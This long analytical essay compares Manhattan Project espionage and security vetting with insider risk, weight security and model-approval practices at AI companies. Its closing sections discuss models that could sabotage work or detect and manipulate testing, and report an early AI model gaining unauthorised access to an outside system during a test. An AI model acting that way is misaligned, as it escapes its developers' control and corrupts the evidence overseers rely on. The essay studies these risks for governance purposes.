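Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, oversaw the intelligence on the bomb and, from late 1944, the Soviet bomb project. One KGB officer wrote that Beria suspected disinformation from the beginning, thinking the enemy might be luring the Soviet Union into enormous spending on work "which had no future". In October 1941 Moscow received the British committee's report that a bomb was feasible, almost certainly from John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London. Nobody acted on it for months, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because Beria thought Cairncross and his fellow agents were too good to be true.

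A second, independent spy in the same laboratory could reduce this kind of suspicion. Fuchs and Hall had volunteered separately, in London and New York, and they used different couriers. To deceive the Soviets, the Americans would have had to plant both men, in two countries, years apart.

Suppose, for illustration, that Beria gave Fuchs's account of the bomb a 60 per cent chance of being genuine. Suppose also that a second spy would agree with a genuine account nine times in ten, and that an independent source would repeat a false one two times in ten. Agreement would then raise the chance that the account was genuine to 87 per cent. If both spies had come through a single channel that the Americans might control, so that a false account would be repeated eight times in ten, agreement would raise it only to 63 per cent. A second source that only repeats the first adds little evidence, just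 as accepting an earlier clearance adds little to it.

David Greenglass was useful to Moscow mainly as a further check on Fuchs's information. A Soviet official asked him for a mathematical formula for the explosive lenses, but he lacked the training to supply one. When Harry Gold later offered to visit Greenglass again on a trip to see Fuchs, Gold's Soviet superior thought the visit was not worthwhile. The Joint Committee's staff concluded that Greenglass's sketches had little value compared with Fuchs's figures, but that his general confirmation of those figures had some value.

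Soviet physicists still had to do the work themselves, even when the spies' reports agreed. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, notes that the weapon designers under Yulii Khariton checked everything because they could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, could not tell most of his colleagues that the information existed, so he presented it as suggestions in seminars and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

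Because the spies' reports overlapped, refusing clearance to any one of them would have deprived Moscow of both his reports and a way to check the others'. But if Fuchs had been refused, Moscow would still have had Hall inside the implosion work.

### How much time the secrets saved

Wellerstein explains that generals like Groves wanted secrecy to make a rival's bomb project slower and more expensive, and Groves never expected it to keep the bomb from other countries for ever. By the generals' standard, the damage from the spying is the time it saved the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

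Most of the early estimates of the time saved came from people who knew the American project well. Groves and Oppenheimer each gave one, and Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave another in a magazine interview, which New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle reported in *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). Holloway could draw on Soviet archives and interviews. The historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* gives no figure, but its account of what held the Soviet project back implies a smaller one.

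| Who | Time saved | Whose information | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves and Oppenheimer | About a year (Oppenheimer: up to a year) | Fuchs | Running the American project |
| Dean, 1950 | One to two years | Fuchs | Fuchs "knew all about" making the bomb |
| Joint Committee's staff, 1951 | At least 18 months | Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Nunn May and Greenglass | How much faster the American project would have gone with the same information |
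| Holloway | About one and a half to three years (a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence) | All Soviet intelligence | Soviet records, and the strength of Soviet physics |
| Gordin | No figure, probably less | All Soviet intelligence | Uranium and industry, more than physics, slowed the project |

The congressional estimate is the best known, but its reasoning is weak. The staff asked how far ahead the American project would have been if the Americans had known early in the war what Moscow learned by the end of 1945. They assumed that the information would have helped both countries equally, but the United States had uranium and factories ready for a design, while the Soviet Union was short of both. The staff also counted Pontecorvo without proof that he had spied during the war, and left out Hall and Seborer.

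Shock at the first Soviet test probably inflated some early estimates of how much time the spies had saved. In September 1948 the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a test and mid-1950 the earliest possible one, so when the test came sooner, it was tempting to blame spies. William Laurence, the science writer of the New York Times, thought they might have saved the Soviet Union as much as ten years. But the bomb was behind the Soviet schedule, because Kurchatov's first target had been 1947.

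Uranium was a large part of the reason. According to Gordin, a trust that Groves controlled had bought 97 per cent of the world's known supply. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its own. That spring, a Soviet team had found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov estimated that this find saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Groves thought Fuchs had saved the Soviets the same amount of time on the whole bomb.

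A bomb needs both material and a design, so a stolen design saves time only if the country would otherwise have had to wait for one. Let $M$ be the time needed to make enough plutonium, $D_0$ the time to reach a working design without spies, and $D_1$ the time with them. Then

$$\text{time saved} = \max(M, D_0) - \max(M, D_1).$$

Suppose the plutonium took 48 months from August 1945, which is roughly right, and the stolen design was ready sooner. The stolen design then saved no time if Soviet physicists would have needed 42 months to design a bomb unaided, but it saved a year if they would have needed 60.

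The first production reactor started only in June 1948, fourteen months before the test. Holloway says technical problems then closed it for a year. The stoppage was probably shorter, since a full year hardly fits between those dates, but it supports the view that plutonium was the bottleneck.

Still, the spies probably saved the Soviet project some time by passing on the warning about plutonium. Without it, Soviet designers might have planned a simpler bomb and not discovered that it would fail until they had reactor-made plutonium to measure. They would then have had to start work on implosion in 1948 or 1949. Los Alamos, with far better resources, needed about a year from the same discovery to its test. The Soviet team might have spotted the danger sooner, because two Soviet physicists had discovered in 1940 that uranium atoms split spontaneously. The experimental reactor, which started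 in December 1946, could also have supplied traces of plutonium to examine.

Ignorance of implosion alone could hardly have delayed the first Soviet bomb much beyond 1952, unless Fuchs also contributed a great deal to the diffusion plants. A uranium bomb does not need implosion, and Holloway says the Soviet Union would have tested one first if it had had the uranium-235. It began producing uranium-235 in 1951.

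The estimate historians have most often repeated is that spying saved the Soviet bomb project one to two years. That seems reasonable, with the lower end more likely for Fuchs alone. Wellerstein is more cautious and thinks the saving is very hard to measure, because Soviet scientists repeated the work independently and had to solve most of the problems of making fissile material themselves.

The stolen secrets did little to hurry the Soviet project while the war lasted. As late as May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov were asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority and told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on it in one way or another, a third of them in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium. The American bomb, used as soon as it was ready, did more than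 any spy to start the Soviet crash programme.

### What Fuchs gave the American bomb

Bethe, Fuchs's superior at Los Alamos, told a reporter days after the arrest that Fuchs had made "an extremely great contribution" and was among the most valuable men in his division. Bethe's praise is good evidence because by then he had reason to play down a spy's importance. Carr and McGehee also credit Fuchs with a major role in developing the implosion bomb. Oppenheimer, writing before the case became public, called the British Mission's overall role in the weapons work "very important and responsible".

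None of them estimated how long the bomb would have taken without Fuchs. Bethe's division had many of the world's best theorists, and Peierls, who knew Fuchs's subject as well as anyone, was there too. Others could have done his calculations, probably more slowly, and a delay of a few weeks seems a fair guess. Even a two-month delay would have moved the test only from July to September 1945.

The effect a two-month delay would have had on the war is uncertain. Stalin had already set a date in August for attacking Japan, and historians disagree about how much that attack and the atomic bombs each contributed to the surrender. A later bomb might have made little difference, or it might have meant two more months of fighting, with very heavy loss of life.

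Checking Fuchs would have disrupted the project far less than refusing him, because officials could have investigated him during his months in New York while he kept working. Nobody yet depended on Hall when the Army cleared him, so haste over these two clearances gained Los Alamos almost nothing. Haste helped more at Birmingham in 1941, when Peierls urgently needed a theorist.

### The congressional verdict on urgency

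The Joint Committee's staff thought the "stresses and strains and urgencies" of a war fought by a three-nation atomic partnership probably contributed most to the lapses. They also blamed the exclusion of the FBI, the alliance with Moscow and security work spread too thinly.

Their "single factor" combines two causes, wartime haste and the partnership with Britain. Greenglass, an American soldier, owed his place partly to the rush to fill technical posts and not at all to the partnership. The partnership mattered more for Fuchs and Nunn May, since the Army took Britain's word for both men and would probably have done so even with another six months. Combining the two causes makes them look like a better explanation than either is alone.

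The lapses continued after the war, which suggests that urgency was not their main cause. The Atomic Energy Commission cleared Fuchs again in 1947, and Harwell gave him a permanent post in 1948. Pontecorvo joined Harwell after 1948 and kept his access to secrets until he fled in 1950. Even during the war, haste did not drive MI5's 1943 review of Fuchs, which took eight weeks.

Hall is a different kind of exception because he became a spy only after the Army had cleared him. The codebreakers had identified him by the time the study appeared, but the government kept that secret, so the public list of cases omitted the one that least fitted the staff's explanation.

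The committee also had a reason to like this explanation, because blaming wartime urgency put the fault in conditions that had ended and not on any official still in office. Its foreword stated that no one was known to have breached American defences since mid-1946, when Congress passed the law that created the committee. Wartime urgency fairly explains how some of the spies got in, but not why British and American officials left Fuchs in place once they had time to look again.

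### After the German threat faded

*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) traces how American officials learned that they were not in a close race with Germany. In 1942 scientists on the American project tried to follow German work through their contacts in Europe but learned little of use. In the summer of 1943 the government gave Groves complete control of atomic intelligence. A little over a year later, his team found strong evidence that the German project was far behind and very unlikely to produce a bomb before the war ended. Groves's analysts persuaded leaders of this despite those leaders' deep faith in German science. Holloway has seen an estimate that the German project employed only about 1,000 people in all.

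Speed had therefore gained nothing against Germany, though in 1942 or 1943 a reasonable government would still have made large sacrifices to guard against the possibility of a German bomb.

At least three of the four spies were already at Los Alamos when the discovery was made, so it came too late to affect most of their clearances. It could still have affected what they revealed, since Fuchs passed on his full description of the bomb in June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered.

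There is no sign that clearance practice changed. Nobody seems to have reviewed the interim clearances or the British assurances in the winter of 1944–45, and in late 1946 Groves was still passing on to his successors people he had cleared despite doubts. Groves and his officers had good reason to keep hurrying, because the war with Japan continued. But Houghton notes that American intelligence had already dismissed Japan as an atomic threat, so after the finding about Germany, a few weeks' delay no longer risked letting an enemy get the bomb first. The finding was secret, and many officers who handled clearances may never have heard of it.

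### How long a check was worth waiting for

A check on the people with the widest access could have delayed the American bomb, but it might also have caught a spy who would bring the Soviet bomb forward. A simple calculation compares the two. Let $n$ be the number of people checked, $s$ the share of them who are spies, and $q$ the chance that a check exposes a spy in time. Let $T$ be the number of weeks by which one spy brings the Soviet bomb forward. Finally, let $v$ be the harm of a Soviet bomb one week earlier, as a fraction of the harm of an American bomb one week later. The longest delay worth accepting, in weeks, is

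$$W = n \times s \times q \times T \times v.$$

Dean said in 1950 that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and one known spy, Fuchs, had comparable knowledge. That suggests a rate of about one spy in 150 people, so a group of 50 would include a third of a spy on average. If a full check exposes three spies in five, as in the earlier example of deep checks, it would expose a fifth of a spy on average in this group. If a spy saves Moscow 52 weeks, as Groves estimated for Fuchs, and a week's delay in wartime is four times as bad as a week gained by Moscow, so that $v$ is a quarter, the longest delay worth accepting is 2.6 weeks.

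| Change to the assumptions | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 weeks |
| A spy saves Moscow two years | 5.2 weeks |
| A spy saves Moscow three months, because uranium sets the pace | 0.7 weeks |
| The check exposes only one spy in five, because Britain keeps its files closed | 0.9 weeks |
| Only one person in 500 is a spy | 0.8 weeks |
| A week's delay is no worse than a week gained by Moscow | 10.4 weeks |
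| A week's delay is as bad as a year gained by Moscow | 0.2 weeks |

The value of $v$ matters most, and setting it is a political judgement that no investigator could have made. Someone who feared that Germany was weeks from a bomb would have set it close to zero. Hall, who feared an American monopoly, would presumably have made it negative.

The rate of spying is known only in hindsight, and an official in 1943 would have had to guess it. The calculation also treats each spy as if he worked alone. If Hall could have replaced half of what Fuchs supplied, catching Fuchs would have saved half as much time, and the first result would fall from 2.6 weeks to 1.3.

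At 80 hours each, 50 checks would have taken 4,000 hours, or four 40-hour weeks for 25 investigators. If all 50 people had stopped work until the last check was finished, the project could have lost up to four weeks, more than the 2.6 weeks the checks were worth. If each person had waited only for his own check, or had started on less secret work, the loss might have been a week or less, and the checks would have been worthwhile under the first set of assumptions.

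When the fear of Germany was greatest, even a two-day halt would have been too long, so Groves was right to let people start before their checks were complete. But he could still have had investigators finish full checks on those 50 people while they worked, with almost no delay. Wrongly refusing people would have delayed the work more. If investigators had found left-wing associations in ten loyal scientists, and losing each one set the bomb back by a week, refusing them all would have delayed it by ten weeks, about four times the delay the checks were worth.

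By the end of 1944 the most extreme assumption in the table no longer applied. If a week's delay by then did as much harm as Moscow gaining four weeks, rather than a year, the delay worth accepting would have risen thirteenfold, from a day and a half to 2.6 weeks. Checking Fuchs again that December would have left about six months to find something before he handed over the design.

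## Vetting the staff of AI companies during a race

The companies competing to build advanced AI also have to decide quickly whom to trust with secrets. Their most valuable files are model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without its maker's safeguards, so stealing them is a little like stealing finished plutonium. The companies also have research secrets, such as training methods and chip designs, that would help a rival build its own model. These are closer to what Fuchs and Hall gave away.

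Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access will misuse it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a good deal about how it handles this risk.

### What Anthropic discloses

In October 2024 Anthropic announced plans for several clearance levels, narrower permissions for each role and an insider threat programme. In May 2025 it activated stricter protections, called ASL-3. These require an employee who needs the model weights to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Other controls limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic reported at the time that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security.

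Anthropic also monitors its servers and employees' computers for signs of malicious insiders, according to its February 2026 report on the risks of its models. By January 2027, it wants to have central records of all its critical development work and use AI systems to search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)".

These documents have much more on controlling access than on vetting. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions "regular-clearance" employees without explaining how anyone gets that clearance. It does not state what a background check covers, how often the company refuses someone, or whether newcomers start work before their checks finish. Anthropic has good reason to keep the details of a check private, since a spy could use them to prepare. But publishing the number of refusals or the average length of a check would help a spy very little.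 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the company's safety roadmap and risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

Anthropic itself acknowledges the largest gap. On 14 May 2025 it changed the scope of its ASL-3 security standard to exclude all "sophisticated insiders". Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Among employees, the standard therefore promises protection only against those who cannot reach the weights. A similar rule at Los Alamos would not have covered Fuchs, whose work gave him access to the bomb's design.

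The controls still apply to these people and presumably deter some of them. But Anthropic presents second-person approval mainly as a way to stop an attacker who has taken over one employee's account. It would do less against a trusted colleague with a plausible reason for access, which Fuchs nearly always had. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

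### Theft for a company and theft for a state

The best-documented insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in May 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models. During the same months he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then began to found his own company in China. His pitch to potential investors was that he could copy Google's technology, adapt it and so produce an AI supercomputer. He moved the documents to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

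Prosecutors charged Ding, a former Google engineer, in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for insufficient evidence of that intent, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the theft counts stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing.

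The prosecution had some evidence of a link to the Chinese state. Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and written that he would help China reach an international level of computing power. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), his lawyer answered that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. An ambitious founder might well flatter a government that hands out money, so the judge's caution seems right for a criminal court. But an employer deciding about access could have acted on much less, such as Ding's undisclosed post as head of a competing company, whether or not the Chinese government stood to gain.

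In October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three related entities. It did not have to prove espionage to do so. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), the law behind the sanctions covers those who engage in or benefit from major thefts of trade secrets.

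An older Google case involved no foreign state. Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving car engineer, stole trade secrets as he left for Uber. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in August 2020 (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*), and President Trump pardoned him the following January.

Both men seem to have acted to advance their careers, whereas the wartime spies mostly acted from conviction, so questions about political loyalty would have revealed little about either man. Like Hall, Ding started stealing only after he had been on the job for some time. By the prosecutors' account, he began in 2022, when a start-up was trying to recruit him, so a longer check in 2019 would probably have found nothing.

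Limits on outgoing data would not have stopped Ding either. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and 50 gigabytes a day can leave a company's systems without raising an alarm, a thief would need 40 days to take the weights. At the same rate, 2,000 pages of 100 kilobytes each, or 200 megabytes in total, could leave in about six minutes. A researcher can also memorise the main idea behind a training method, though not a set of weights, much as Fuchs wrote down equations from memory before he met his courier.

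The judge's ruling overturned Ding's economic espionage conviction, which the Justice Department had called the first related to AI. The shortage of proven cases is weak evidence that states have no agents in these companies. In 1948 the Army knew of no spies who had worked at Los Alamos, although there had been at least four.

### Haste and early access

AI companies hurry because they fear one another, as Groves feared Germany. In its policy, Anthropic makes an argument Groves would have recognised, that if one developer stopped to add protections while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company therefore separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that once AI systems can replace a company's researchers, controls should be strong enough that no malicious insider, including the chief executive,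 could use the models to cause a catastrophe. It does not promise to meet that standard alone. GovAI thinks admitting such limits is better than keeping commitments a company will not follow.

The policy also commits Anthropic to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. The delay would last until the company can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Groves's team on the Manhattan Project had comparable evidence about Germany by the end of 1944, but clearance practice apparently stayed the same. Anthropic's promise may seldom take effect, because the company concedes that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether it is ahead.

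Letting people start before their checks finish is less dangerous at an AI company than it was at Los Alamos, where an interim clearance gave access to the same secrets as a full one. A company can give a new researcher useful work while withholding access to the model weights. Research secrets circulate more freely than weights do. Anthropic cuts passages from its public safety roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, yet it gives the uncut version to every full-time employee, and at least 200 employees receive its risk reports in full. It does this so that informed staff can object if a public version is misleading. That is a real safeguard, but a spy on the staff could read the same documents, just as Fuchs could attend Oppenheimer's colloquium.

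Stricter separation would slow the work, and companies can measure by how much. In 2026 Anthropic built prototype environments with extreme security practices, mainly to find out how much these would reduce productivity. Szilard and Groves argued for years about how much compartmentation hindered the work, but they had no such measurements.

### What an employer cannot find out

MI5 had an informant among the German exiles and could read Fuchs's mail. The FBI could tell Lansdale whether it held a file on someone. A company has none of these powers. It can call referees, check degrees and search public records, but it cannot compel a witness to talk or ask an allied intelligence service for a name in a captured notebook. It must also obey laws that the wartime Army could ignore. In California, where several of the leading AI companies are based, an employer may not control its employees' political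 affiliations, so Lansdale's rule against communist sympathisers would be unlawful there.

Companies have one advantage over Groves, because nearly all their secrets are on computers they own. They can record who opened which file and when, which the censors at Los Alamos could not do for a blackboard. These records help only if someone acts on them in time. According to the original indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, a method that helped him avoid immediate detection. A colleague also allegedly scanned Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China. About 20 months passed between the first uploads and his resignation.

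A government could make up some of the difference by checking names for companies, as the FBI did for the Army. These checks would have the same weakness as in 1943, when "nothing on file" could mean that nobody had looked. A company that treated this answer as a clearance would also not know how thorough the check had been.

### Foreign-born researchers

American AI research depends on people from abroad at least as much as the British bomb project depended on refugees. In 2022, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Many people therefore object that tighter vetting would in practice cast suspicion on Chinese researchers, and that the best of them would go elsewhere.

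This objection has a good deal of historical support. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, over alleged communist ties. It kept him in the country for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, after critics complained that it treated scientists of Chinese origin as suspects.

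Birthplace was also a poor guide to who would spy at Los Alamos. Three of the four known spies there were born in America, and the fourth, Fuchs, came from Germany but worked for the Soviet Union. A rule against people born in enemy countries would have excluded Fuchs, but also Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls.

Such a rule performs badly even if birthplace helps somewhat to predict theft. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people can see a company's most valuable secrets, and 300 of them come from a rival state. One in 200 of that group would steal secrets, compared with one in 1,000 of the others. On average, the company then has 2.2 potential thieves, 1.5 of them from the rival state.

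| Policy | Potential thieves stopped | Harmless people excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the 300 | 1.5 | 298.5 |
| Controls on all 1,000 that stop half of thefts | 1.1 | 0 |
| Controls on all 1,000 that stop seven in ten | 1.5 | 0 |

The example assumes that people from the rival state are five times as likely to steal as other staff, but excluding them would still lose the company nearly a third of its key people. Controls on all staff would prevent as much theft as the exclusion if they stopped about seven thefts in ten, and they would also catch some of the thieves who come from elsewhere. No one knows whether any company's controls are that good.

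The best reply to the objection is that companies can vet people for their conduct instead of their origin. A company can require everyone to declare outside jobs, company directorships, and money or promises from any government, and check the answers again each year. Ding's employer might have used these questions to catch him in a lie that was grounds for dismissal, and the same questions would have applied to Levandowski.

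A state can threaten a researcher's parents if they live within its reach, a pressure that someone whose family is in Ohio does not face. A company that ignored this would leave its employees exposed, but asking only Chinese staff about their families would be discrimination. A confidential way to report threats, with a promise that nobody loses a job for using it, would protect both the researcher and the secrets better than a refusal to hire. Restrictions can also fall on the wrong person. Britain barred Herbert Fröhlich from fission work but cleared Klaus Fuchs.

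### Other organisations' employees

Much of an AI company's security depends on people it does not employ. Claude runs on cloud services owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop their own AI models. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders. The published list of requirements does not include a right to see how a partner vets its staff. Groves had a similar arrangement with the British Mission, accepting Britain's clearance of its members.

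*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's 2025 promise to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams must cover any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. This is a fair reading of the promise, but it does not show that these companies have attempted espionage, and they would risk enormous contracts if they did. Britain had a similar incentive to be honest with Groves, though, and an official in London still advised leaving out what MI5 knew about Fuchs.

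Contractors can receive wider access than the public does. The Next Web reported one such case in 2026 in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside testers also use models before release, and some work for government bodies that vet their own staff, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, after models misbehaved in outside testers' systems, the company asked organisations that test its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to commit to certain best practices. Such commitments are better than none, but they do not guarantee security. The British Mission, which included the spy Klaus Fuchs, also arrived with written assurances.

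### The cryptographic findings

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Foreign intelligence services would obviously be interested in these findings. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods.

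The statement does not give the number of people who still have access or explain how the companies chose them. Restricting access is still the right kind of measure, because a mathematical weakness may fit on a few pages, too little for any limit on outgoing data to stop. A short list also makes thorough checks practical, as it would have at Los Alamos. But people who learned of the findings before the restriction still know them, so the companies need to include those people in any check.

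The US government apparently wanted even fewer people involved. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and confine further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement. They argued that "American labs are not the only research labs", and their own experience supports this, since two teams found weaknesses independently. Good vetting therefore cannot keep the mathematics secret for long, but it can allow time to replace the vulnerable systems. Both companies plan to replace their own by mid-2027.

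### Evaluators inside the companies

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it was not law as of 4 December. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the evaluators' access, funding and independence.

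Evaluators of this kind would examine models and safety practices but would not vet a company's researchers, so they would do little directly about a future case like Ding's. They would also have deep access themselves, so somebody would have to clear them too. Anthropic's current rules for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports cover expertise, candour and financial ties, but not security vetting.

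If the evaluators were government employees, the state could investigate them with powers that no company has. But if the state told the company only that an evaluator was "cleared", the company would be in the position Groves was in with the British Mission. It would do better to ask what the inquiry covered, when it took place and what level of access it was meant to support, and, whatever the answers, to limit what each evaluator can copy.

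## Approving AI models under a deadline and on another body's word

AI companies also have to decide how far to trust the models they build. Advanced models now write code inside these companies, work for hours without supervision and help to develop their own successors, so approving a model for this work is in some ways like giving an employee a security clearance. A company can learn more about a model than Groves could about a physicist, because it can run the same model through thousands of tests and read what it writes. But rivals are usually close behind, which puts pressure on the company to decide quickly, and most people who depend on its decision see only a summary of the evidence.

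### Safety cases and propensity evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. A safety case for an AI model can rest on evidence of what the model is able to do, or on propensity evidence, meaning evidence of what it is inclined to do. An Oak Ridge worker who did not know what his plant made could reveal little, whatever his loyalties. Fuchs knew nearly everything, so keeping the secret depended on what he was inclined to do.

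The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy recommends that, once a model could plausibly commit serious sabotage, its developer make "a strong argument" that the model will not. At first this argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As models improve, the developer would probably have to add monitoring, limits on the model's access and evidence that it lacks the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

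OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allowed a developer to argue either that a model was too weak to cause severe harm by itself or that it reliably followed human values and instructions. Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* called for a safety case before the general release of a model that had reached one of its critical capability levels. For deceptive models, it relied mainly on assessing whether they were capable of reasoning well enough to undermine human control.

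Propensity is harder to test because the model may behave differently in situations nobody tried. Anthropic says it cannot make guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

### Less time to test

Shorter testing weakens propensity evidence in a way that is easy to calculate. If a model misbehaves seriously in a share $p$ of tasks, the chance that $N$ independent tests all go well is $(1-p)^N$. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives

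$$p \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

After 10,000 clean tests, testers can be fairly confident only that the model misbehaves in fewer than 3 tasks in 10,000. If customers give it ten million tasks, that rate still allows up to 3,000 serious incidents. With half as many tests, the limit would be 6,000. Even these limits assume that the test tasks resemble the real ones.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days for evaluations that had once taken months. OpenAI's framework from the same month relied on a growing set of automated tests to keep up with more frequent updates. Automation helps with the arithmetic above, since a computer can run 10,000 tests overnight, but someone still has to design the tests and read the surprising results.

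A fixed timetable can cause haste too. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late because its teams wanted to improve how they drew out the model's full abilities. To avoid rushed work, it then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. The change probably improved each round, but it also meant that a new ability could go unmeasured for twice as long.

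### Thresholds and rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version turns some of those commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

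The change divided people who follow the company. The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that some of the old requirements were distorting safety work. A critic in the LessWrong discussion replies that going from an unconditional policy to a conditional one is a massive change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think the company broke its word. The critics are right about the size of the change, but some unilateral commitments remain. GovAI notes that Anthropic still promises at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

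The other two companies had made similar exceptions. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it promised to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

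These exceptions are based on the reasonable point that one company's restraint achieves less if others carry on. But a company has to judge its rivals from outside, as Washington judged Germany, and can easily think them more advanced or more careless than they are. If it is wrong, it lowers its safeguards needlessly. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts and announce the change is useful because rivals could correct a mistake.

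A company can also move a threshold without mentioning competitors. Anthropic's policy calls for much stronger protections once AI doubles the pace of progress, relative to both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR estimated Anthropic was already progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On these estimates, Anthropic is near the threshold and possibly past it.

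Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons to redraw a threshold when a model approaches it, since that is often when people discover that the old wording was vague. Readers could judge such changes better if Anthropic always published a model's results under both the old and new definitions.

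Anthropic handled an earlier doubt well. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. Despite its conclusion, it published the kind of report on sabotage risk that it had promised for stronger models. MI5, by contrast, had treated a similar lack of proof about Fuchs as a reason to leave him alone.

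### Past good conduct

The August report supports its safety argument with eight main claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.) To support that claim, the report first cites Anthropic's experience with its earlier models.

Earlier models are relevant evidence because the company trained them similarly. But their good record depends partly on how hard anyone looked. The same was true of Fuchs's record when Bosanquet counted his quiet years at Birmingham in his favour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a test that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The company discovered this in August, so for about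 seven months the model's record looked better than it was.

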